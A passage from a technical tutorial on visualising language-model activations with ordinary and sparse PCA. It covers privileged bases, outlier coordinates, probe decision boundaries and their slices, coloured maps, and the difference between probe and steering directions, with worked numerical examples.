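| 300 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 99.9% |

Adding a second axis with 10 other coordinates raises the best accuracy in the plane to only 66%, and the in-plane share of $u$ is 0.02. The axis label would also be worthless, because all $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of 10 coordinates explain the same variance and the set listed in the caption would be there by chance.

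If a rotation moves the concept onto the first coordinate, that coordinate has variance 10 and all the others have variance 1. Sparse PCA then finds the concept exactly, even with $k = 1$, and the threshold is again right 99.9% of the time. The two layers hold the same information, and ordinary PCA produces the same plot for both.

A sparse approximation is worst when the direction's weights are spread evenly. A random direction has some large weights and many small ones, and keeping only the 10 largest of 1,000 typically gives a cosine of about 0.29 with the full direction and an accuracy of about 81%.

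### Neurons after a nonlinearity

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

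The nonlinear function makes these coordinates special. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(3, -1)$ into $(3, 0)$. Rotating $(3, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(2.83, 1.41)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(3, -1)$. Applying ReLU in the rotated coordinates therefore gives a different result. Researchers call a coordinate system that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason single neurons in these blocks are more likely to be meaningful than single coordinates elsewhere.

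"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested how concentrated concepts are by using sparse probes, linear probes limited to at most $k$ neurons. It covered over 100 properties of text in seven models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad properties, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, many neurons each responded to several unrelated phrases, and the models represented compounds such as "social security" with combinations of neurons. Representations were sparser on average in larger models, but some properties split across more specialised neurons and others did not change. These models are now old and small, so the proportion of properties following each pattern may differ in current ones.

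More recently, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the block's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on tests of whether the set reproduces the behaviour on its own and whether removing it destroys the behaviour.

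Both results support trying sparse PCA on feed-forward neurons, but neither shows that it would work there. Sparse probes use labels to select neurons, and Arora and colleagues selected theirs by their effect on the output. Sparse PCA selects neurons by variance, so it misses a dedicated neuron that varies little. Also, 200 neurons, even spread across many layers and token positions, are far too many to list in an axis label.

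### The residual stream

Many activation plots use different coordinates, those of the residual stream, which is the running sum that each attention layer and feed-forward block reads from and adds to. These layers and blocks read and write through matrices, which can be changed to compensate for a rotation of the stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes a case where this compensation is exact. In a transformer with RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling activations, rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's function unchanged.

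In theory, coordinate 1,203 of the residual stream is no more meaningful than a random direction. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. Randomly rotating the model's weights changed its loss by only a tiny fraction. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread across all 1,280 of them, contributing about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of its size to each.

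To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values moved from the coordinates of the residual stream to the coordinates the layers used for their computations. A transformer therefore doesn't need the alignment, and something in training produces it. After ruling out normalisation and rounding errors, they suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

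Later work supports the suspicion. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up to their experiments, explains the difference with a thought experiment. If a researcher rotates a network's parameter space, trains the network and undoes the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Park and others replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) showed that Adam is unaffected only by reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Sparse PCA also ignores only those changes. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon are unaffected by all the rotations that Singh studied, so residual-stream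 coordinates may mean less in models trained with them.

A coordinate can have unusual statistics without standing for a concept. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that earlier work had not shown what kind of direction these privileged bases select. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine Pythia models with the same architecture but separate training runs and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. Such a comparison could easily miss a few aligned outliers among 512 coordinates, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence about Adam. But it suggests that a list of residual-stream coordinates from one training run is of little use for understanding another.

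### Outlier coordinates

Outliers are also the coordinates that a method based on variance picks first. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and a researcher collects 1,000 activations. One coordinate equals 1,000 for a single input and 0 for all the others, so its variance is about 999. Every other coordinate has variance 1. The outlier then accounts for about 20% of the total variance, and both kinds of PCA make it the first axis. The plot shows one dot at the far right and 999 dots stacked in a narrow band. With ordinary PCA, the strange plot at least makes the problem visible. Sparse PCA also labels the axis with a single neuron, which readers can mistake for a discovery.

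Real layers can be more extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance on the first ordinary component in the middle layers of several models. They then left out the first token of each text, where the largest values often occur, and finally all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text:

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
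|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of tokens. In Pythia-160M, the first component explained 5% of the variance in the initial embeddings, 93% at layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, its share stayed near 4% or 5% throughout. These figures are for ordinary PCA, but the huge activation values sit in a few coordinates, so a sparse component should be able to capture most of the same variance.

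Other samples of text and models give milder results. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, with a range of 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held about 19%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds. Researchers therefore have to check the particular model, layer and tokens they plot.

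Outlier coordinates can strongly affect a model's output even when they are unrelated to the classes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four early models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated measures of similarity between activations. Setting those coordinates to zero changed the models' predictions less than their dominance would suggest. In some newer models, the outliers are essential. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of an early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction had no visible effect. The dominant direction helps control attention and would be equally important for true and false text.

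Plots of whole statements usually take the activation at the last token. This avoids the first-token problem but not every outlier, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions correlated strongly with position and punctuation. To check for outliers, a researcher can list the five coordinates with the largest variance and see whether a few inputs account for that variance. The researcher can then scale every activation to the same length, or refit without those coordinates and publish both versions.

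### When examples are scarce

The strongest statistical argument for sparsity is that ordinary PCA estimates directions badly when there are many more coordinates than examples. Suppose the true covariance matrix is $I + \ell vv^\top$. Every direction then has variance 1 except $v$, which has $1 + \ell$. Let $\gamma = d/n$ be the number of coordinates per example. As $d$ and $n$ grow together, the squared cosine between $v$ and the first component that PCA estimates tends to

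$$\frac{1 - \gamma/\ell^2}{1 + \gamma/\ell} \quad \text{if } \ell > \sqrt{\gamma}, \quad \text{and to } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Two classes whose means are 6 apart correspond to $\ell = 9$, as in the 1,000-coordinate example, and means 4 apart correspond to $\ell = 4$. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives these squared cosines:

| Examples | $\ell = 4$ | $\ell = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
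| 200 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With 200 examples and $\ell = 9$, the gap between the class means shrinks from 6 along the true direction to about 2.9 along the estimated axis, and the midpoint threshold classifies about 92% of examples correctly instead of 99.9%. With $\ell = 4$, the true direction would still classify 97.7% correctly, but the estimated axis is essentially unrelated to it, and the classes appear mixed. In theory, the estimated axis starts to align with the true direction at this $\ell$ only above $4096/4^2 = 256$ examples.

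Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Principal Components Analysis in High Dimensions*, argued that data of this shape need some reduction in dimension before PCA. They proposed keeping the coordinates with the largest variance and running PCA on those. Suppose $\ell = 9$ and $v$ has equal weight on just 10 of the 4,096 coordinates. Those 10 each have variance 1.9, and the rest have variance 1. With 200 examples, the estimated variance of a noise coordinate is typically off by about 0.1, and the largest of the 4,086 estimates is about 1.4. A cutoff of 1.5 therefore keeps nearly all of the 10 coordinates and almost none of the noise coordinates. PCA on just those 10 has $\gamma = 0.05$, and the squared cosine rises from 0.23 to 0.99.

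The remedy fails when the concept is less concentrated. If $v$ has equal weight on 100 coordinates, each has variance 1.09, which is within the noise. More elaborate methods can do better for intermediate cases, but they also depend on sparsity. Paul and Johnstone (2012) proved in *Augmented Sparse Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data* that combining coordinate selection with PCA reaches the best possible rate of convergence, but only under certain sparsity conditions. Nadler, in *Discussion*, a comment on Johnstone and Lu's article, states that the data must be sparse in a basis known in advance. This condition matters most for activations, and there is a reason to expect feed-forward neurons to meet it, but much less reason to expect that of the residual stream.

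Real layers also differ from the model behind the formula because their noise varies across coordinates and is not independent. A rule that keeps the coordinates with the largest variance would keep the outliers first. But the problem of too many dimensions does seem real. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) excluded extreme activations and found that the effective dimension of the residual stream is around 90% of its number of coordinates, compared with about 60% for attention layer outputs.

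### Published uses of sparse PCA

Direct applications of sparse PCA to network activations are still hard to find. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an overview of ways to extract interpretable structure from neural representations, describes work with sparse coding and sparse autoencoders, which use a different kind of sparsity.

The closest comparison of sparse and ordinary PCA uses images. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) reduced images to 100 to 200 components and trained a small neural network on the component scores. For handwritten digits, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, or roughly 39 of 784 pixels. The sparse and ordinary versions were almost equally accurate on normal images, but the sparse version lost less accuracy when the images were altered to cause mistakes.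 In one test on digits, its accuracy stayed above 95% while the ordinary version's fell below 80%.

This shows that sparse components can preserve class information, but under favourable conditions. Each pixel has a fixed place in the image, so the coordinates are meaningful from the start, and a hundred components can together cover the image, whereas a plot has only two components.

### Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis

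Sparse autoencoders, the best-known sparse method in interpretability, are easy to confuse with sparse PCA. Both approximate the matrix of activations as $X \approx TV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are directions and $T$ contains the amount of each direction in each input. Sparse PCA makes $V$ sparse, so each axis uses few neurons, but every input generally has a non-zero score on every axis. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes, training a sparse autoencoder penalises feature activity so that only a small fraction of features are active for any given input. This makes $T$ sparse, while each feature's direction may use every coordinate in the layer.

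The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained also have many more directions than the two axes of a plot. They have four times as many features as the activations have coordinates, which is 14,336 features for Qwen-2.5-7B. At most 64 features can be active at each token.

The zeros in $T$ also make sparse autoencoders independent of the coordinate system, at least in principle. If a researcher rotates the activations and the autoencoder's directions together, the reconstruction error and the penalty stay the same. An autoencoder can therefore represent the evenly spread concept in the 1,000-coordinate example as easily as the concentrated one. Sparse PCA has the advantage that its labels refer to actual neurons, but someone who wants to know which concepts a layer holds has little reason to prefer it.

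Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then looks for directions along which the scores are as far as possible from a normal distribution. In the 1,000-coordinate example, the scores along $u$ form two separate humps, while the scores along any perpendicular direction are normal. With enough data, ICA can therefore find $u$ in either coordinate system, and it would do so even if $u$ had less variance than other directions.

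In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA consistently outperformed ordinary PCA when probes could use only a few components, and was competitive with published sparse autoencoders. They conclude that a non-normal distribution is a better sign of an interpretable direction than high variance, which counts against both kinds of PCA. However, ICA needs many examples. Liu and Han used a million activations per layer, and had to scale each one to the same length to limit the influence of outliers. ICA components also generally mix all the neurons, so they don't provide short labels.

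### Testing the coordinates with a random rotation

A researcher can check directly whether a layer's own coordinates suit sparse PCA. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who rotated their activations at random and found that the signs of a privileged basis vanished. The same control works for a sparse component:

1. Deal with outlier tokens and coordinates, since they would pass this test for the wrong reason.
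2. Fit a component with $k$ coordinates and record its variance on held-out data.
3. Multiply all the activations by a random rotation matrix and repeat the fit with the same $k$.
4. Do this for perhaps 20 rotations and compare the results.

In the 1,000-coordinate example with $k = 10$ and unlimited data, a random rotation typically gives a variance of about 1.8. If the concept sits on one coordinate, the variance in the original coordinates is 10, well above 1.8, and the list of neurons reflects something real about the layer. If the concept is spread evenly, the original coordinates give a variance of only 1.09, less than a random rotation typically gives. When the original coordinates do no better than random ones, ordinary PCA is the better choice, because the neurons named on a sparse axis would be no more informative than random directions.

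## Drawing the class means and the decision boundary

Class means are easy to add to a plot once the axes are fixed, because each one is a single point. A probe's decision boundary is a surface with thousands of dimensions, and it usually doesn't project to a line on the plot. Researchers instead draw a slice through the surface, the boundary of a new classifier trained on the two sparse PCA scores, or a coloured map of the probe's output. These can look identical, so researchers have to state in the caption which one they drew.

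### Class means and the distances between them

Averaging the dots of one class gives the same point as averaging the full activations and projecting the result. With the components as the columns of $V$ and the overall mean $\mu$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V^\top (x_i - \mu) = V^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \mu\Big).$$

This holds for ordinary PCA, sparse PCA and corrected scores, because each score is a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant. Computing the means both ways is a quick way to test the plotting code. If the results differ, one computation probably used a different $\mu$ or skipped the column scaling.

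The order of averaging and scaling matters when each activation is scaled to the same length, because this scaling is not a weighted sum. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 1) have the mean (1.5, 0.5). If they are scaled to length 1 first, their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which points in a different direction. If the researcher fitted PCA to scaled activations, the class means must come from scaled activations too.

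Distances between means are less reliable. With perpendicular unit axes, the plotted distance is the true distance multiplied by the square root of the in-plane share of the difference of means, $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. This share is at most 1, so the plotted distance is never larger than the true one, but means that are far apart can still have markers that coincide.

This guarantee does not hold for overlapping sparse components. With the components $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ from the earlier example, if the means differ by (3, 1), a distance of 3.16, their usual scores differ by (3, 3), so the markers appear 4.24 apart. Replacing the second component with a perpendicular one in the same plane restores the guarantee. The two axes also need the same scale. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the frame, which changes angles in the picture, including the one between a boundary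 and the arrow from one mean to the other.

### The projection of a flat boundary

The boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ projects to a line only if $w$ lies in the plotted plane. Otherwise, the projection covers the whole plot.

To see why, let $P$ be the projection matrix of the plane. Split $w$ into its projection $Pw$ and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to the plane, and suppose that $w_\perp$ is not zero. Pick any point in the plane, $x_0 = \mu + Vz$. Moving from $x_0$ along $w_\perp$ does not change where the activation appears on the plot, but it does change the probe's score. The activation

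$$x = x_0 - \frac{w \cdot x_0 + b}{\|w_\perp\|^2}\, w_\perp$$

has a score of exactly zero, because $w \cdot w_\perp = \|w_\perp\|^2$. So a boundary point lies directly above or below every point of the plot. If $w_\perp = 0$, the score depends only on the position within the plane, and the boundary projects to a line.

In the four-sentence example, the probe for truth had $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = -2$, so its boundary contains every activation where neuron 3 has the value 2. The plot uses only neurons 1 and 2, so any dot on it could belong to an activation on the boundary or on either side of it.

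Using the probe's weight vector $w$ as one axis of the plot avoids the problem, because $w$ then lies in the plotted plane, which it almost never does when the axes come from ordinary or sparse PCA.

### A slice through the mean

The most direct substitute is to intersect the boundary with the plotted plane. Every activation in the plane has the form $\mu + Vz$, and putting this into the probe gives

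$$w \cdot (\mu + Vz) + b = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad (V^\top w) \cdot z + (w \cdot \mu + b) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a line if $V^\top w$ is not zero. The line shows how the probe classifies activations that are exactly average in every direction the plot leaves out.

Hardly any real activation is like that. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, measure how far each data point lies from the plotted plane and highlight the points within a chosen distance. They also give a formula for the share of points in such a slice if the data fill a ball evenly. In 4,096 dimensions, a slice that extends 99% of the way from the plane to the edge of the ball would contain fewer than one point in $10^{16}$. For the same reason, *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (2021) warns that slices at arbitrary positions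 are mostly empty, and recommends slicing where there are data.

For a flat boundary the emptiness does less damage than it would for a curved one. Let $r$ be the part of $x - \mu$ that is perpendicular to the plane. The probe's score is then

$$(V^\top w) \cdot z + (w \cdot \mu + b) + w \cdot r,$$

so each activation has its own dividing line, parallel to the drawn one and shifted by $|w \cdot r| / \|V^\top w\|$. A researcher can show this by shading a band around the slice whose half-width is the standard deviation of $w \cdot r$ divided by $\|V^\top w\|$. If the band covers most of the dots, the line says little about how the probe classifies them.

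The slice also depends on the point it passes through. In one constructed case, a quarter of the examples are positive, the class means are 4 apart, and the difference of means has an in-plane share of 0.25. The classifier assigns each activation to the nearer mean. On the plot, the markers are 2 apart, and the overall mean is 1.5 from the positive marker and 0.5 from the negative one. In the slice through the overall mean, the boundary crosses the line through the markers 2 units from the overall mean, half a unit beyond the positive marker. Both markers are therefore on the negative side, even though the classifier assigns both means to the correct class.

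Slicing through the midpoint of the class means fixes this. For a slice through any activation $c$, with the plotted position $z_c = V^\top(c - \mu)$, the line is

$$(V^\top w)\cdot(z - z_c) + w \cdot c + b = 0.$$

If $c$ is the midpoint, the line passes halfway between the markers. When the two classes are equally common and there is no third class, the midpoint is the overall mean, so using either as $c$ gives the same line.

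### Slices on sparse axes

If sparse components are not perpendicular, the slice formula depends on which scores the plot shows:

| Scores $z$ on the plot | Line for a slice through the mean |
|---|---|
| Usual, $V^\top(x-\mu)$ | $w^\top V (V^\top V)^{-1} z + w\cdot\mu + b = 0$ |
| Corrected, $(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(x-\mu)$ | $w^\top V z + w\cdot\mu + b = 0$ |
| From scikit-learn, with ridge penalty $\rho$ | $w^\top V \left(I + \rho (V^\top V)^{-1}\right) z + w\cdot\mu + b = 0$ |

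Suppose the components are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and a probe tests only whether neuron 2 is above its average. An activation with neuron 1 one unit above its average and neuron 2 at its average lies on the boundary, and its usual scores are $(1, 0.8)$. The formula in the first row gives the line $z_2 = 0.8 z_1$, which passes through that point. The formula for perpendicular axes would give a horizontal line that does not pass through the point.

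If the researcher divided each column by its standard deviation before PCA but trained the probe on the original activations, they also need to multiply each weight in $w$ by its neuron's standard deviation before multiplying $w$ by $V$. The constant $w \cdot \mu + b$ still uses the original $w$.

### A derivation that treats the slice as the projection

A derivation in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) has this problem. The paper studies language models that classify a text after seeing labeled examples in the prompt. The model chooses between the words "positive" and "negative" using a linear classifier on its last hidden state, where $w$ is the difference between the two words' output vectors. The paper plots 2,048 hidden states from OPT-2.7B, an older open model, on the first two ordinary principal components and draws this classifier's boundary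 as a line.

The appendix justifies the line with the identity $VV^\top = I$, which would mean that dot products before and after PCA differ only by a constant. The identity does not hold when PCA drops a component. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $V^\top V = I$, but $VV^\top$ is the projection matrix $P$. With two components, the diagonal entries of $P$ add up to 2, while those of the identity matrix add up to the number of coordinates. After the constant shift that the appendix describes, the line shows where the decision boundary meets the PCA plane through the mean. The classifier may still be right about dots on the wrong side of this line.

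The paper's main conclusion is that assigning each hidden state to the nearest class mean works better than comparing the probabilities of the label words. This still holds because it doesn't depend on the plot. The comparison used full hidden states from six models on ten data sets, and the nearest-mean method beat the strongest earlier method by about 20%.

### How often a slice agrees with the probe

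Suppose the overall mean lies on the boundary. The probe's score is then the sum of an in-plane part $A$, which determines the side of the slice, and an out-of-plane part $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are uncorrelated and follow a normal distribution, a dot falls on the side that the probe assigns to it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}},$$

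where $\rho$ is the correlation between $A$ and the full score $A + B$.

The formula can be proved geometrically. Dividing $A$ and $B$ by their standard deviations and plotting one against the other gives a round cloud. The lines $A = 0$ and $A + B = 0$ cross at its centre at an angle of $\arccos \rho$. The slice and the probe disagree in the two opposite wedges with this angle, which together contain a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the cloud. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula. The formula is a version of a result on the probability that two correlated normal variables are both negative, which SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits to Sheppard in 1898.

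| Correlation $\rho$ | Dots on the side the probe assigns |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.2% |
| 0.3 | 59.7% |
| 0.6 | 70.5% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |

Agreement rises slowly with correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.95, one dot in ten is on the wrong side of the boundary, and a reader could easily mistake those dots for the probe's errors.

The agreement depends on the variance of the data as well as the in-plane share of $w$. Let $w$ have length 1, with an in-plane part of length 0.1 along an axis where the data have a standard deviation of 10. In all other directions the standard deviation is 1. The in-plane share is only 0.01, but $\sigma_A = 0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and $\sigma_B = \sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$. This gives $\rho \approx 0.71$ and an agreement of 75%. PCA selects directions with high variance, so this effect usually raises the slice's agreement.

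Ordinary PCA also makes $A$ and $B$ uncorrelated on the data used to fit it. Sparse PCA does not, so the slice can put more than half of the dots on the wrong side. In a constructed example, neurons 1 and 2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, neuron 3 is independent of both, and the plot shows neurons 1 and 3. The probe gives neuron 1 a weight of $-0.5$ and neuron 2 a weight of 1. The slice holds neuron 2 at its average, so on the plot the score seems to fall as neuron 1 rises. But in the data, neuron 2 rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of neuron 1, so the score rises by $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The correlation between the in-plane part and the full score is $-0.45$, and only 35% of the dots fall on the correct side.

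For sparse axes, a better boundary is the line where an ordinary linear regression, fitted to predict the probe's score from the two plotted scores, predicts zero. In this example, that line classifies 65% of the dots the same way as the probe. With ordinary PCA, the regression gives the same line as the slice through the mean, so it can be used for both kinds of plot.

Activations from two well-separated classes are not normally distributed, so the formula is only a guide. The agreement is easy to measure on held-out activations and should be reported in the caption, for example: "The line is the boundary of a probe trained on all 4,096 coordinates, sliced at the mean. 74% of held-out dots lie on the side the probe assigns."

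### A new classifier trained on the two scores

Many published lines are boundaries of a new classifier trained only on the two scores, rather than slices of a boundary in the full activation space. The plot shows such a boundary exactly, because the classifier uses no other inputs. In activation space, its weight vector is a combination of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so it lies in the plane. If any line on the plot separates the classes, they are also linearly separable in the full activations, but classes that no line on the plot separates may still be separable there.

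*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary PCA plots with logistic regression boundaries to study safety prompts, instructions placed before a user's question to discourage harmful answers. Zheng and colleagues gave eight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. One line separated most harmful questions from harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Another separated the questions that the models tended to refuse from those they answered. Safety prompts moved harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal. They concluded that the prompts make these models more likely to refuse but do not noticeably help them recognise harm.

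Zheng and colleagues built a method on this finding. They trained its refusal classifier on the first four scores and found that the third and fourth usually had weights close to zero. Dropping those two scores would therefore hardly move the classifier's boundary, so a line on a two-axis plot represents it well. Other directions can still matter to the model. When they optimised safety prompts without penalising changes outside the four components, the models' average win rate on a test of general instructions fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

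A more flexible classifier can't recover information that the axes leave out. In *Neural Network Characterization and Entropy Regulated Data Balancing through Principal Component Analysis*, Yevick and Hutchison (2023) trained networks on the first three ordinary principal components of images of handwritten digits. The digits 0 and 1 lie at opposite ends of the first axis, and the networks rarely confused them with other digits. The digit 9 overlaps with 4 and 7 in these components and was much harder to classify. A network with two extra layers, which can draw curved boundaries, had nearly the same accuracy for each digit as a linear one.

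A suitable caption for a decision boundary fitted in the plane of the plot is "Line: logistic regression refitted on the two plotted scores, held-out accuracy 81%. A probe on all coordinates reaches 96%." Without the second number, readers may assume that classes that overlap on the plot overlap just as much in the layer.

### Coloured maps

A coloured map extends the slice to the whole background. For each point $z$ of the plot, the software computes the activation $\mu + Vz$, runs the classifier on it and colours the point by the output. Computing a full activation from the point's two coordinates is called an inverse projection. Debian's *_sparse_pca.py*, a copy of scikit-learn's sparse PCA code, includes an `inverse_transform` function for this.

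For a linear probe, the edge between the two colours is exactly the slice through the mean, so the map adds only how quickly the probability changes on either side. The colour behind a dot is still not the probe's output for that dot, because the dot's activation lies off the plane. Colouring each dot by the probe's output on its full activation solves this. Wherever a dot's colour then differs from its background, the omitted directions changed the result.

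Maps are more useful for classifiers with curved boundaries, which no single line can describe. Laa and colleagues trained a classifier with a curved boundary on three measurements of wines. A slice showed that one class occupied a roughly spherical region, which a plain projection hid. With five measurements and another classifier, the boundary looked almost straight in the projection but curved near the centre in the slice. *UnProjection* (2021) uses inverse projection to find the regions where several image classifiers disagree.

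*ShapDBM* (2026) tested how well a learned inverse projection recovers the original images from their positions on a map. For one set of photographs, the reconstructions did not resemble the originals at all. The paper argues that this is acceptable because such maps are meant to show a classifier's behaviour, not the data. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know how the classifier behaves somewhere in its input space. Readers of an activation plot usually want to know how the classifier treats the plotted examples, and the colour of the dots is better evidence of that than the background colour. The caption can say: "Background: probe output for activations in the plotted plane. Dots: probe output for the full activations."

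### Why the best boundary is not perpendicular to the line between the means

A classifier that chooses the nearer of two class means has a boundary that crosses the middle of the arrow between them at a right angle. This boundary is the best one only in special cases, such as when the activations within each class vary equally in all directions.

Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, the covariance of the activations around their own class mean. The gap between the class means along a direction $w$ is $w \cdot \delta$, and the standard deviation within a class is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. The ratio of the two is largest when

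$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This classifier is called linear discriminant analysis. If the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same $\Sigma$, no classifier is more accurate than this one with its threshold at the midpoint.

Suppose the class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and both neurons have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives $w \propto (1, -0.8)$. Neuron 2 has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them alone, but it predicts part of the noise in neuron 1. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2 removes that part and leaves a standard deviation of 0.6. The accuracy is $\Phi(1/0.6)$, or 95.2%, compared with $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, along the difference of means. The better boundary is tilted about 39 degrees from the perpendicular to the arrow between the means, which looks like a mistake even when the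 plot is correct.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. The filter is the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern. In the example, $\Sigma(1, -0.8)^\top = (0.36, 0)^\top$, which points from one mean to the other.

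The formula also shows how a slice relates to a refitted line. With ordinary PCA, the two lines are parallel if both classifiers use linear discriminant analysis on the same activations and $\Sigma$ is invertible. If the classes are also equally common, they coincide. The lines are parallel because $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points in the same direction as $C^{-1}\delta$, where $C$ is the total covariance. PCA's axes are eigenvectors of $C$, so restricting the problem to two of them does not change their relative weights. Sparse axes are generally not eigenvectors of $C$, so the two lines can point in different directions.

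$\Sigma$ often has no inverse, because a layer has more coordinates than the researcher has examples. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and smaller values correct more strongly for the covariance. They tested the whole range on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. On held-out examples, the probability that a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one was 0.96 to 0.98 near the best $\lambda$, but only 0.60 to 0.89 along the difference of means. Guessing would give 0.5. The cosine between the difference of means and a direction near the best probe was 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. A boundary drawn at a right angle to the difference-of-means arrow would therefore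 understate how well a probe can separate the classes in these layers.

A direction that works better as a probe can work worse for steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations to change its output. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models with each direction, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it had 76% to 100% of the effect, but this fell to 22% to 54% when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

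Marks and Tegmark had found a similar contrast in LLaMA-2-13B with directions computed from statements about cities. Adding the difference of means to the model's activations on false statements moved its answers 77% of the way to its answers for true ones, while adding the logistic regression direction moved them 13%. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the figures were 58% and 55%, so the size of the gap depends on the model. On a plot, the arrow between the means is therefore a better guide than the tilted line to how the model's output might be changed, although the line better shows how well a probe can read the label.

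## When the plot leaves out the concept

Two classes can overlap completely on a PCA plot even though a linear probe separates them almost perfectly. Both ordinary and sparse PCA choose their axes by variance, so they can leave out a low-variance direction that separates the classes well. Sparse PCA can also miss a concept whose direction is spread over many neurons, because each of its axes is limited to a few.

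### A concept on the third component

In this constructed example, a layer has six coordinates, and two classes are equally common. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The class means are the same on every coordinate except the fourth, where they are 3 and −3.

| Coordinate | Variance within each class | Gap between class means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
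| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
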